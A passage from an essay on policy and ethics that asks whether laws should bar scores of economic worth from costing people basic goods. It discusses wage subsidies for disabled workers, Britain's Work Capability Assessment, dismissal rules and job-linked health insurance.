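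A ban on score-based loss of basic goods follows Anderson's idea that some things must not depend on a person's success in the market. It would still allow commission pay and let a hospital stop a dangerous surgeon from operating. A disabled worker who packs boxes for 30 hours a week at $4 an hour earns $6,240 a year, so the ban would allow this wage only if other income covered the rest of the cost of basic goods. That income could come from the wage subsidy Sandel describes, in which the government raises low hourly pay toward a target wage. If it paid half the gap between $4 and a target of $16, the worker would get $10 an hour. The employer would still pay for the worker's output, but the worker's living standard would depend less on it.

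This rule is hard to apply to agencies that measure need. Britain's Work Capability Assessment gives people points for what illness or disability prevents them from doing, and someone with too few points can lose extra support. The rule seems to forbid taking money from a claimant because of a score for economic capacity, but without any assessment the office could not tell who needs the support. Lawmakers would have to permit scores that measure need and forbid those that measure what a person is worth to the economy. The benefits office could then no longer refuse someone a training course because of poor job prospects. Lawmakers would also have to decide which courses are basic goods. These probably include a course that gives someone a realistic chance of a job, but not a third course in spreadsheet software.

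The rules on reuse and basic goods work well together because they cover the uses of a score that are hardest to justify to the person scored, while allowing ordinary commissions and appraisals. They would not stop the insurer from ranking its clerks and dismissing the ten ranked lowest. Preventing that would take a law requiring a good reason for dismissal, such as Montana's.

The effect of a rule protecting basic goods also varies by country. A German clerk who loses her job keeps her health insurance, so the rule would not affect her dismissal. An American clerk may lose her insurance along with her job, so a court could read the rule as a ban on nearly every dismissal based on a score. Congress could avoid this by separating health insurance from employment, as it largely did for people with kidney failure in 1972.
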